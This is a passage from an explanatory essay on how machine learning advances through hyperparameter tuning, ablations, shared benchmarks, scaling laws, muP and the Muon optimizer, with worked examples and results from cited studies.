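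The 2017 comparison left ε at its default. When Choi and colleagues tuned only the settings tuned in 2017, Adam again did worse. When they also tuned ε and the momentum setting, all four optimizers reached nearly the same test error. The best values of ε differed by a factor of 10 billion across four tasks. A variant of Adam did best on one large image task with ε at 9,475.

Some optimizers still did better than others after fair tuning. On a transformer language model, Adam reached the target error in 60% as many steps as momentum. Choi and colleagues also used a little theory to recognize that the published comparison was flawed. They knew from the formulas that a well-tuned Adam should at least match momentum, and the published result contradicted this.

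Cooper, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Hyperparameter Optimization Is Deceiving Us, and How to Stop It*, repeated the example and found that one search range supported the conclusion that simpler optimizers beat Adam, while another supported the opposite. Statistical tests did not protect against this, because they measure how much results vary within a search, not how they would change if the researcher had picked another range.

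Cooper and colleagues imagine a demon that can run any searches it likes within a fixed amount of computing time and show the researcher only some of the results. If the demon could persuade the researcher either that Adam is worse or that it isn't, the researcher should believe neither. The paper proves that a modified random search can guard against such contradictions, though the search can't guarantee that its conclusion is true. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) repeats the simpler advice that researchers should explain how they chose their ranges.

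### Faster optimizers for language models

The same problem returned with large language models. By 2025 many papers had claimed that new optimizers trained them 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, a form of Adam that also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of the alternatives on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. It measured speed by the amount of training text each optimizer needed to reach the same loss. If AdamW needs 13 billion tokens and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

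For the smaller models, they tuned each optimizer by changing one setting at a time and keeping any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003, until no change did. Hill climbing like this can miss the best settings, but they tuned every optimizer the same way.

Much of the claimed progress came from a poor baseline. In several papers, the baseline was a model of about 100 million parameters trained using AdamW with settings from GPT-3. Changing only the step size made AdamW up to twice as fast, as large a speedup as most of the papers claimed for their new optimizers.

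| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured on models up to 520 million parameters | Measured at 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious AdamW | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | no significant gain | not tested |

Soap's inventors had tuned their baseline separately, and their claim came closest to the measured value. Using identical settings for every optimizer would also have been unfair. Lion, which came from a program search, works best when it shrinks the weights at a rate of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW. Wen and colleagues also found that the loss curves of different optimizers can cross several times near the end of training, so successive halving could easily discard the optimizer that would have finished best.

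Part of the gain was real. The fastest optimizers, including Muon and Soap, all adjust a layer's weights together as a table, whereas Adam adjusts each weight separately. But at 1.2 billion parameters, Muon's lower loss no longer led to better benchmark scores (an average of 66.98, against 67.15 for AdamW). A formula fitted to the results predicted that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

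Developers of much larger models chose Muon anyway. Kimi K2, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 all used it or a variant, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). The shrinking gain may also have been partly due to settings. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), Wen, Dang and colleagues used an idea from theory to hold the overall size of each weight table fixed, instead of relying on gradual shrinking of the weights. With that change, Muon's speedup at 1.2 billion parameters was 20–30%. An 8-billion-parameter model also reached a lower loss than with AdamW, though the team chose the settings for both runs by hand.

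Which optimizer is better depends on how much tuning a team can do. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), a comparison on small models, Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 paired runs on equal data. But with a single setting picked at random, Muon was expected to fall 13.66% short of the best result, compared with 7.52% for AdamW. The ranking also depends on which score is used. In *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, Li, Gai and colleagues (2026) found that models trained with AdamW did better after further training on a specific task when they had seen enough text in their main training.

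### A rule fitted to 3,700 models

A developer can't run 60 trials of a model that costs millions of dollars to train. One alternative is to search thoroughly with small models, fit a formula to the best settings, and use it to predict the best settings for a large one. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Predictable Scale*, training 3,700 language models on a total of about 100 trillion tokens and using nearly a million GPU-hours.

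For each combination of model size and amount of data, they ran a grid search over the step size and the batch size, which is the number of tokens the model processes before each update. They used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters and 2 to 100 billion tokens of text. On a graph with logarithmic scales, the best settings fell close to straight lines, so they fitted lines by ordinary least squares. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text, the result, which they call the Step Law, is:

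best step size = 1.79 × N^(−0.713) × D^(0.307)

best batch size = 0.58 × D^(0.571)

Doubling the model's size lowers the best step size by about 39%. Doubling the data raises it by 24% and raises the best batch size by 49%.

To test the rule, Li and colleagues kept one case out of the fit, a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 100 billion tokens. For this case, the formulas give a step size of about 0.0016 and a batch of about 1.1 million tokens. The team also trained 120 models of that size with different settings. The loss at the predicted settings was within 0.09% of the lowest loss they found, while the losses from four older formulas were 0.37% to 0.95% away from it. The rule also came within 0.25% of the lowest loss on text with much more computer code, and within 0.5% on mixture-of-experts models.

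These errors are small partly because the loss changes little around the best settings, so a somewhat wrong step size can still give a nearly perfect result. This helps anyone using the rule, but it makes the test a weaker check on the formula itself.

### Is a fitted rule a kind of understanding?

In terms of the four degrees of understanding illustrated by the yellow glass, researchers can use the Step Law to predict when a setting works and how much worse a different one would perform. The law doesn't explain why the exponent is −0.713. Li and colleagues admit this and hope that someone will derive the rule from first principles.

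Johannes Kepler's third law of planetary motion had the same limitation. He found from observations that the square of a planet's year is proportional to the cube of its distance from the Sun. The law was accurate, but he could not use it to predict the constant for moons orbiting Jupiter. Isaac Newton later showed that the constant depends on the mass of the body at the centre, so astronomers could work it out for other systems.

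The Step Law has already proved inaccurate outside the range of its data. *Does Step Law Transfer to Small-Scale Language Models?* (2026) tested it on models with 0.25 to 2 million parameters, at least 30 times smaller than any that Li and colleagues used. The predicted step size was typically four times too large, and the error grew as the models got smaller. *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) found that the straight lines themselves hold only locally, and that errors in extrapolation add directly to the cost of training. Developers mostly want predictions for larger models, where searching for settings is too expensive and they can't easily check whether the line is still straight.

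Some newer work explains a little more. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) fits a formula for the loss that treats the number of training steps and the batch size separately, then derives the rule for the best batch size from it. Other researchers derive rules for settings from theory. *Configuration-to-Performance Scaling Law with Neural Ansatz* (2026) instead trains a model on records of past runs to predict the loss for any proposed settings, without choosing a formula in advance. That may give better predictions, but it leaves people with even less to reason about.

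Hyperparameter search is some of the best evidence for the argument from success without theory, which holds that improvement doesn't require deep understanding. An automated researcher could run the grids and fit the lines as well as a person. But someone still has to decide which settings to vary and over what range, and Choi and colleagues' results show how much depends on those choices. They acknowledged that their first guesses drew on experience with particular models and optimizers, and described the ranges in the literature as "the sum total of our community's experience". An automated researcher could copy those ranges for familiar methods. For a new kind of model, it would have to search much more widely or have some idea of where to look.

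## Ablation studies and shared benchmarks

Tuning a system's settings can raise its score without showing which parts of the system caused the improvement. To find out, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or replace one part, train the system again and measure how the result changes. They compare whole systems on shared benchmarks. Neither method requires a theory, and both can give wrong answers.

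### Reading an ablation table

Suppose a team adds parts A, B and C to a baseline that scores 70, and the new system scores 79. Its ablation table might look like this.

| System | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 79.0 | |
| Without A | 74.0 | −5.0 |
| Without B | 78.9 | −0.1 |
| Without C | 76.0 | −3.0 |

If repeat runs differ by about half a point, A and C clearly help and B may do nothing. But the table only measures what each part adds when the other two are present, at this size, on this benchmark and with these settings, so A might add more or less to another system.

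Removing one part at a time fails badly as a test when two parts do the same job. If A and B each add 5 points to a baseline of 70, but together also add only 5, then removing either one alone leaves the score at 75.

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| **Without A** | 70 | 75 |
| **With A** | 75 | 75 |

Suppose a system scores 75, and still scores 75 without part A or without part B, because each part makes up for the loss of the other. The ablation table would list zero effect for each, but a team that removed both for that reason would lose 5 points. Something like this may happen with batch normalization and dropout. Ioffe and Szegedy removed dropout from their network because they thought batch normalization already provided some of the same benefit.

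Parts that work only in combination cause the opposite error. If A and B do nothing separately but together raise the score by 5 points, removing either one lowers it by 5. The drops in the table then add up to 10 points, twice the actual gain.

Testing every combination would show how the parts interact, but ten parts make 1,024 combinations. A team can run fewer tests by adding each part to the baseline as well as removing it from the full system. In the redundant case, adding A to the baseline gains 5 points but removing it from the full system loses none, and this disagreement tells the team to look further.

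Settings can also distort an ablation. Without batch normalization, Ioffe and Szegedy's network could not train at the larger step size that suited the normalized version, so an ablation at that step size would have made batch normalization seem responsible for all of the network's accuracy. For a fair ablation, researchers therefore have to retune the system after removing a part, which multiplies the work.

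Hugging Face used ablations to choose the design of SmolLM3. The team accepted a change if it raised the scores, or if it did not affect them but brought some other benefit. For example, standard attention has many "heads" that each store their own record of the text so far. In SmolLM3, four heads share one record, which cuts the memory needed for those records to a quarter. The scores in the test runs were about the same, so the team kept the change. The team also removed word-position information from every fourth layer, which was meant to help with long texts and did no harm on short ones.

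Decisions like these depend on finding no difference, so noise matters more than usual. If chance moves scores by a point, a test can easily miss a loss of 0.3 points, and ten such losses would add up to 3 points.

### Changes to the transformer that did not carry over

Many published improvements come with an ablation table in which the new part helps. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, a team led by Sharan Narang at Google tested whether such improvements hold up outside the paper that proposed them. The team reimplemented more than 40 changes to the transformer in one codebase and trained a model with each, using the same settings and mostly at about 223 million parameters. Most of the changes made no meaningful difference or made the model worse. According to a later paper, about five were real improvements.

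Most of the changes that helped were of three kinds. Some were small, such as gated layers or RMSNorm. Others made the model bigger or slower. The rest were first developed in the same software that Narang's team used, so they may have depended on some unreported detail of that software.

Errors in the team's versions could also explain the failures, so the team asked the inventors of 12 techniques to check them. Six replied, all saying the versions were correct. Poor settings were another possible cause, so the team tried 25 configurations of one failed design, the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two beat its first result, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the ordinary transformer's 2.182. The team tested only one design out of dozens this way, and others might have gained more from tuning.

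In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise at Tencent with newer ideas and larger models. They tested 19 changes on a model with 1.2 billion parameters and scored each by its average across 12 benchmarks. Three runs of the unchanged baseline with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. Six changes scored more than two standard deviations above the baseline, six scored more than two below it, and seven fell in between.

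When researchers test many changes, some useless ones can look like improvements by chance. If 19 useless changes each have a 5% chance of looking significant, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%. Zhao and colleagues therefore divided the 5% threshold by 19. Only two changes, Softpick and HybridNorm, passed. Zhao's team then retrained some of the models with 3 billion parameters.

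| Change | What it does | Gain at 1.2 billion (points) | Gain at 3 billion (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softpick | Sets small attention weights to exactly zero | +0.93 | +0.95 |
| HybridNorm | Normalizes at different places in attention and feed-forward layers | +0.67 | Training failed |
| QK-Norm | Normalizes the numbers that attention compares | +0.53 | +1.39 |
| QK-Norm with GELU gating | Adds a different gated layer | +0.34 | +1.69 |
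| Sigmoid attention | Sets each attention weight separately, so they need not add up to 1 | −16.12 | −18.03 |

HybridNorm failed with all three seeds, each time between steps 2,800 and 3,500, so the failures are unlikely to be bad luck. The case for Softpick is also weaker than it looks, because a direct comparison of three Softpick runs with three baseline runs gave a p-value of 0.0053, above the strict threshold of about 0.0026.

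The smaller models were still useful. All seven promising changes that finished training at 3 billion parameters beat the baseline at that size too, although Zhao and colleagues had only one baseline run there. The ranking at 1.2 billion did not predict the ranking at 3 billion, since the best change at 3 billion had been only seventh at 1.2 billion. Training loss could not have replaced the benchmarks either, because sigmoid attention's loss was only 2.4% above the baseline's but its average score fell by 16 points.

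Like Narang's team, Zhao and colleagues didn't retune each method, and some methods may help only in much larger models. Even so, the two studies suggest that a published gain is weak evidence that a change will help someone else. The field seems to improve through a few changes that keep working when many people try them, while most others disappear.

### Why shared test sets should stop working

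That filter works only if the benchmarks can be trusted, and statistical theory gives good reasons to doubt them. Test data should play no part in building a model, but researchers competing on a popular benchmark see which methods scored well, build on those, and test again on the same questions.

An extreme example shows how much damage this can do. Suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers to a test of 10,000 yes-or-no questions. The luckiest set will score about 51.6%. But each score contains a little information about the correct answers, so the cheat can do better by reversing every set that scored below 50%, then answering each question by majority vote across all 1,000 sets. The combined answers will score about 60% on this test and 50% on any new one.

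Researchers don't do this on purpose, but tuning on a test set can have a similar effect. According to the essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, statisticians said to keep test sets locked away, but machine learning researchers put them on the internet. More than 15,000 papers reported results on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten categories, and each may have involved many more tests than it reported.

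### The rebuilt ImageNet test

By the late 2010s, researchers had been competing for years on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. If they had overfitted to its test images, the newest models should have done little better than older ones on new images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a new test set of 10,000 images in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019). They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers nearly the same instructions as the original project had. Then they ran old and new models on both test sets.

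| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking hardly changed. The results lay close to a straight line:

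new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 70% on the old test would score about 57.5% on the new one, and a model that scored 80% would score about 68.6%. So a gain of 10 points on the old test became a gain of about 11 on the new one, whereas overfitting should have made the gains shrink.

The same thing happened on CIFAR-10, where the slope was 1.69. The older methods in that comparison included random features, the technique for which Rahimi and Recht had won their award. It ranked 31st on both tests.

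The scores probably fell because the new photographs were slightly harder. Recht and colleagues had recorded how many workers agreed that each photograph belonged in its category. When they built another test from the photographs with the most agreement, average accuracy was 2 points higher than on the original test. The choice of photographs changed average accuracy by about 14 points, even though both new tests had correct labels. An accuracy figure such as 83% therefore means little unless the test is named. Recht and colleagues also couldn't rule out that reuse of the original test had inflated every model's score by the same amount, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

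Machine learning competitions hosted by the company Kaggle provided a cleaner comparison. Competitors see their scores on a public leaderboard as they work, but a separate set of data, used only once, decides the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared the two rankings in more than 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Nobody had to recreate a test set years later, so a harder new test set could not distort the result.

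### Why reuse did less harm than expected

Recht and colleagues suggested two explanations. The first is that researchers pay attention only to clear improvements. The computer scientists Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt had designed a leaderboard called the Ladder, which publishes a new score only if it beats the previous best by a set margin. The cheat with the random answers would learn very little from it, because it would publish almost none of the 1,000 scores. A research community that ignores tiny gains may protect itself in the same way.

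The second explanation is that the models are alike. Suppose two models are equally accurate, and on 96% of 10,000 images they are either both right or both wrong. Chance then affects only the other 4%, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.2 points. If their mistakes were unrelated and each was right 75% of the time, the standard deviation would be 0.6 points. Similar models are therefore easier to rank correctly, and luck has less effect on the results even when many are tried. Recht and colleagues found that neural networks shared many errors on CIFAR-10, but they had little evidence for preferring one explanation to the other.

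Both protections have limits. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) describes a weakness in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the test set is small. A similar problem arises in tuning, when a search replaces a good setting with one that has a better validation score but does worse on new data. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such loss in about 60% of tuning runs and some loss in the rest.

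Automated researchers could weaken the first protection. A program that runs thousands of experiments a day and acts on every small gain behaves more like the cheat than like a community that waits for clear improvements. It would need larger or fresh tests for the same reliability.

### Frictionless reproducibility

If benchmarks worked better than theory predicted, they may also explain the field's success. The statistician David Donoho makes a similar argument in *Data Science at the Singularity* (2023). He attributes rapid progress to "frictionless reproducibility", which combines three practices: sharing data, sharing code that others can run at once, and competing on a task with a public score. A researcher can then repeat somebody else's experiment within minutes, change one thing and publish the result for others to build on.

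Donoho supports the claim by looking at research that lacks one of the three.

| Missing practice | What researchers lack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shared data | A common dataset | Clinical research on private patient records |
| Shared code | A way to build on each other's methods | The million-dollar Netflix Prize, for predicting film ratings |
| Competition | A defined task with a score | Open-ended exploration of a dataset |

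This is a weak kind of ablation, with fields of research in place of models, because clinical research also differs from machine learning in cost, regulation and how long an experiment takes. Donoho mentions the billions of dollars that companies spent on staff and computing, but treats the money as something that could have improved other methods just as well as neural networks. Progress may have depended on the money as much as on the sharing.

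GPT-4 is another, more recent problem for the argument. OpenAI announced it in 2023 without releasing the code or data that others would need to repeat the work, but the model was a large advance. A big company can still share code, data and scores among its own staff, so the three practices might matter even where the public sees none of them.

Frictionless reproducibility also makes research easier to automate. Donoho notes that a script can often fetch the code and data and run a modified experiment without a scientist. An automated researcher needs this ability, along with a score for deciding which changes to keep. This supports the argument that machine learning can succeed without theory, at least for tasks that already have a trustworthy benchmark.

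### Recht's later position

Ben Recht, who co-wrote the alchemy talk, became one of the strongest defenders of this view. On his blog in 2025, he argued that open data, open code and competition had driven progress. He also argued that classical statistics, such as significance tests, error bars and guarantees about performance on new data, had given the field bad advice. He saw little need for long lists of robustness checks, since anyone who doubts a method can run the code. The only rule he wanted was a stronger expectation of openness.

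One piece of advice he rejects concerns the size of models. The average squared error of a prediction, leaving aside noise in the data, splits into two terms:

average squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average prediction is from the truth, and variance is how much predictions change when the training data changes. Apart from noise in the data, a model's average squared error is its squared bias plus its variance. Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, points out that this formula is always true but does not force one term to rise when the other falls, though textbooks have used it to argue that researchers must trade one against the other and avoid very complex models. Suppose the right answer is 10. A simple model that always predicts 8 has a squared error of 4, all from bias. A more complex model that predicts 7 or 13 equally often, depending on its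 training data, has a squared error of 9, all from variance. A still larger model might predict 9.9 or 10.1, with a squared error of 0.01.

He is right about that formula and about the fear of reusing test sets, at least large ones. But the broader claim goes too far. His own ImageNet study used confidence intervals to show that chance could not explain the drop in accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues needed repeat runs and a significance threshold to separate two promising changes from many doubtful ones. Running someone's code is also a poor substitute for error bars when a single run takes thousands of GPU-hours.

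His complaint about alchemy is largely compatible with his later praise of competition, because the two answer different questions. In 2017 he and Rahimi asked what people should know about methods they use in health care and other serious work. In 2025 he explained what had made the methods improve. He never denied that poorly understood methods could succeed, and the rebuilt ImageNet test is a good example of the better experiments that *An Addendum to Alchemy* had asked for.

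In 2017 Rahimi and Recht complained that experiments had become contests to beat benchmarks, but by 2025 Recht was crediting those contests with the field's success. Recht (2026) writes in *Benchmarking Culture* that machine learning "has no foundation beyond evaluation", adding that he means this as a description, not a recommendation. He also doubts that any leaderboard can determine the value of generative AI, since people now judge it as a product. His later view is compatible with wanting more understanding, but it gives researchers less reason to wait for it.

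### When leaderboards mislead

The ImageNet and Kaggle studies compared models under fixed rules. Published comparisons are often looser. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020) examined methods that train a network to place similar images close together. Papers had often claimed to more than double the accuracy of decade-old methods. The 2020 paper found that, under equal conditions, the improvement over the years was marginal at best. The earlier papers had used shared datasets, but many comparisons used different networks and settings for different methods, and researchers commonly used the test set to decide when to stop training.

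*Why We Must Rethink Empirical Research in Machine Learning* (Herrmann, 2024) traces such failures to confusion between exploratory research, which looks for promising ideas, and confirmatory research, which tests a claim fixed in advance. It argues that most machine learning experiments are exploratory but researchers present them as confirmatory. As a warning, it quotes a review that found no benefit from machine learning over logistic regression, a much older statistical method, for clinical predictions. Recht could reply that the community sorts out the good ideas later, as it did with changes to the transformer, but later sorting doesn't protect a hospital that acts on a single paper.

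A benchmark can also reward progress on the wrong thing. In a discussion of Donoho's article in *19 ways of looking at data science at the singularity* (2024), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman worried that it was hard to tell how much of the field's success came from overfitting to standard benchmarks. She had just seen a graph showing that guaranteed resistance to deliberately misleading inputs had barely improved in seven or eight years, while scores elsewhere rose quickly.

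Competition damaged the measurement in Chatbot Arena, a popular ranking of language models. Users type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, and a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta privately tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4.

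The winner's curse inflates the best of many scores even if the versions are identical. Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four models between them. The margin of error was about 20 points either way, which implies a standard deviation of about 10. The best of 27 identical models would then score about 20 points too high on average. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

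Companies also received very unequal amounts of data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google got 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared 29.7%. To measure the data's effect, they trained versions of one model with different amounts of it. Raising the data's share of the training mix from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but did little for other tasks. Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the same leaderboard, but their test with identical models is simple enough for anyone to repeat.

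Stable rankings on ImageNet therefore don't guarantee stable rankings of language models. A post from Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* argues that a benchmark can give inaccurate scores and still rank models correctly, but warns that training aimed at the benchmark can distort the ranking. Language models are also trained on huge collections of web text, which may include the test questions. The Max Planck essay suggests giving every model the same training on a task before testing it, so that a model can't rank higher just because its earlier training included more of the material.

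Another problem with combining many tasks into one ranking is that adding new models can reverse the order of existing ones. Suppose a leaderboard ranks models by their average position on three tasks, and model X beats model Y on the first two but loses on the third. X leads, with an average of 1.33 against 1.67. Then two weak models enter. They finish behind both X and Y on the first two tasks, but behind Y and ahead of X on the third. X's positions are now 1, 1 and 4, an average of 2, while Y's are still 2, 2 and 1, so Y takes the lead.

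Singh and colleagues recommended that Chatbot Arena ban the withdrawal of scores and limit each company to a few private versions at a time, such as three. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, think competitions offer a better model because their organisers have long experience of keeping cheats from the answers. The team works for Kaggle, so it has an interest in the matter. But statisticians had already recommended Kaggle's basic defence, a final test that competitors can't see and that counts only once.

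## Where theory has guided practice

Premise 2 of the argument from success without theory is that people improved AI without understanding it. Tuning, ablation and benchmark competitions fit this premise well, since nobody needs a theory to run them. But the premise is too strong if theory led researchers to some important methods or saved them a long search.

### Copying settings from a small model to a large one

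The best step size usually changes with a network's width, the number of units in each layer. In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained simple image networks of different widths and found that the best step size shifted by roughly a factor of ten between 256 units and 8,192. The best step size for the narrowest network gave very bad results on the widest one.

They explained the shift with a network small enough to work out by hand. It has one input, x, and n units. Each unit multiplies x by a weight u, and the output multiplies each result by a second weight v and adds them up:

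output = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + uₙvₙ) × x

In the usual set-up, the u weights start as random numbers of typical size 1, and the v weights as random numbers of typical size 1/√n, where n is the width. Positive and negative products mostly cancel, so the output starts at about the size of x regardless of the width.

One step of gradient descent adds θu to each v and θv to each u, where θ is a number that depends on the error. The change to the v weights adds the term θ(u₁² + u₂² + … + uₙ²) to the output. Squares are never negative, so they don't cancel each other, and this term grows in proportion to n. The change to the u weights adds a similar term with the squares of the v weights, but that term stays near θ at any width. The table gives both changes for x = 1 and θ = 0.01.

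| Method | Width 100: change due to v | Width 100: change due to u | Width 10,000: change due to v | Width 10,000: change due to u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same step size at every width | 1 | 0.01 | 100 | 0.01 |
| Step size divided by width | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| Each layer rescaled separately | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Dividing the step size by the width keeps the output stable, but the u weights then have almost no effect, so the first layer of a wide network hardly learns. Yang and colleagues instead rescaled each layer separately, a method called maximal update parametrization, or μP. In this network, the v weights start at a typical size of 1/n and their step size is proportional to 1/n, while the step size for the u weights is proportional to n.

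The exact rule depends on the optimizer. For a transformer trained with Adam, the step size for the hidden layers is inversely proportional to width, and the step size for the input layer stays the same. If 0.004 works best for the hidden layers at a width of 256, the rule gives 0.00025 at a width of 4,096. A team can therefore tune a narrow model thoroughly and use the rescaled settings for a wide model without tuning it.

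| Large model | Small model used for tuning | Cost of tuning | Loss with published settings | Loss with copied settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million parameters | 13 million | About one full training run of BERT-large | 1.731 | 1.683 |
| A version of GPT-3, 6.7 billion parameters | 40 million | 7% of the main training run | 2.03 | 1.98 |

For BERT-large, an older language model, the team tried 256 random combinations of settings on the small model. Copying the settings to the large one without rescaling them made training diverge. The GPT-3 comparison is less well controlled. The team found too late that its baseline handled word positions differently, and it had to train the new model at higher numerical precision because training often diverged. Some of the gain may have come from those differences.

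Theory came before the method here. In earlier work, Yang and Hu had asked what happens as a network's width grows without limit. They found that under any scaling that lets the network learn without diverging, its internal features either stay frozen during training or keep changing. μP is the scaling in which they change as much as possible. *Tensor Programs V*, the fifth paper in the series, describes μP as the first major practical benefit of that theory. Li, Zheng and colleagues, by contrast, needed thousands of training runs to fit their rule for the step size.

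Yang and colleagues couldn't explain why the best step size stops changing much at a much smaller width than performance does. Tuning on a small model depends on this difference, because the small model's best step size has to match the large model's, but the large model has to perform better to be worth training. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) later proved that the step size carries over from small models to large ones, but only for linear networks.

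Researchers have since extended μP to other architectures, including the mixed designs in *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026). Developers of the largest closed models seldom publish their settings, so it is hard to say how many use it. It has several known limits:

- Settings that control overfitting, such as dropout, don't carry over, because the right amount also depends on the data.
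- *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reports that copying works mainly early in training, unless the team also adjusts how fast the weights shrink.
- Researchers disagree about whether settings carry over to deeper networks, according to *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026). The same paper needed a new set of rules for its own type of transformer.
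- Particle physicists who tried μP saw clear instability in their largest networks, as *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026) describes.

The theory behind μP led to a useful method, but researchers in one large experimental study questioned one of its assumptions and found a different rule that worked at least as well.

### Scaling laws

A developer also has to decide how large a model to train and on how much text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found that a language model's loss falls in a regular way as its parameters, data or computing power increase. Some of the trends held over a range of more than ten million to one. Details such as the number of layers made little difference.

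Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, described the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, by the formula:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited text, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited data. The team estimated from experiments that E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

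The formula suggested that Google DeepMind's Gopher was too large for the amount of text it was trained on. The cost of training is roughly proportional to the model's size (N) times the amount of training text (D), so a model a quarter of the size can be trained on about four times as much text for the same money. The team trained such a model and called it Chinchilla.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Extra loss from limited size | Extra loss from limited data |
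|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 |

The formula gives a loss of about 1.94 for Chinchilla and 1.99 for Gopher. Chinchilla did beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, and it scored 67.5% on MMLU, more than 7 points higher than Gopher.

Kaplan and colleagues recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann and colleagues analysed more than 400 models in three ways and concluded instead that both should grow by about the same factor, roughly 3.2. Between the two studies, several companies trained models with 137 to 530 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens or fewer.

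The mistake came mostly from how the experiments were run. Training usually lowers the step size gradually, which helps the loss settle. Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same number of tokens and used losses measured partway through. A model measured halfway, while its step size is still high, has a higher loss than one whose schedule ends there. This made short runs look worse than they would have with schedules of the right length, and so exaggerated how fast the best model size grows. Many of the models also had fewer than 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes.

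*Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the constants in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula and the narrow margins of error around them. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the team's well-known rule of about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest training loss for a fixed training budget, while many developers want a small model that is cheap to run. SmolLM3, for example, was trained on nearly 3,700 tokens per parameter.

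Like the Step Law, a scaling law supplies the second of the four degrees of understanding. A developer can use the formula to work out the best size by calculus instead of training a hundred large models. But nobody derived the formula's exponents from principles. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list explanations based on the structure of the data or the tasks, but admit that no theory can reliably predict the exponents in realistic settings. Kaplan and colleagues' error lasted two years partly because there was no independent theory to check their fitted lines against.

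### Muon

Muon is harder to classify because both theory and competition contributed to it. It takes an ordinary momentum update and orthogonalizes that update. A layer's weights form a matrix, a table of numbers that turns one list of numbers into another. An update to the matrix typically changes the layer's response to some inputs far more than to others. Orthogonalizing the update makes those changes equal in size while keeping their directions.

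Suppose the gradient for a layer with two inputs and two outputs is the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2). It multiplies the input (1, 1) by 3, giving (3, 3), but leaves (1, −1) unchanged. The orthogonalized version has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), and scales both inputs by the same factor, 1.

| Update | Rows | Stretch of (1, 1) | Stretch of (1, −1) | Predicted drop in loss, if the largest stretch is 1 |
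|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 1 | 3.33 |
| Adam without its running averages | (1, 1), (1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Orthogonalized | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 4 |

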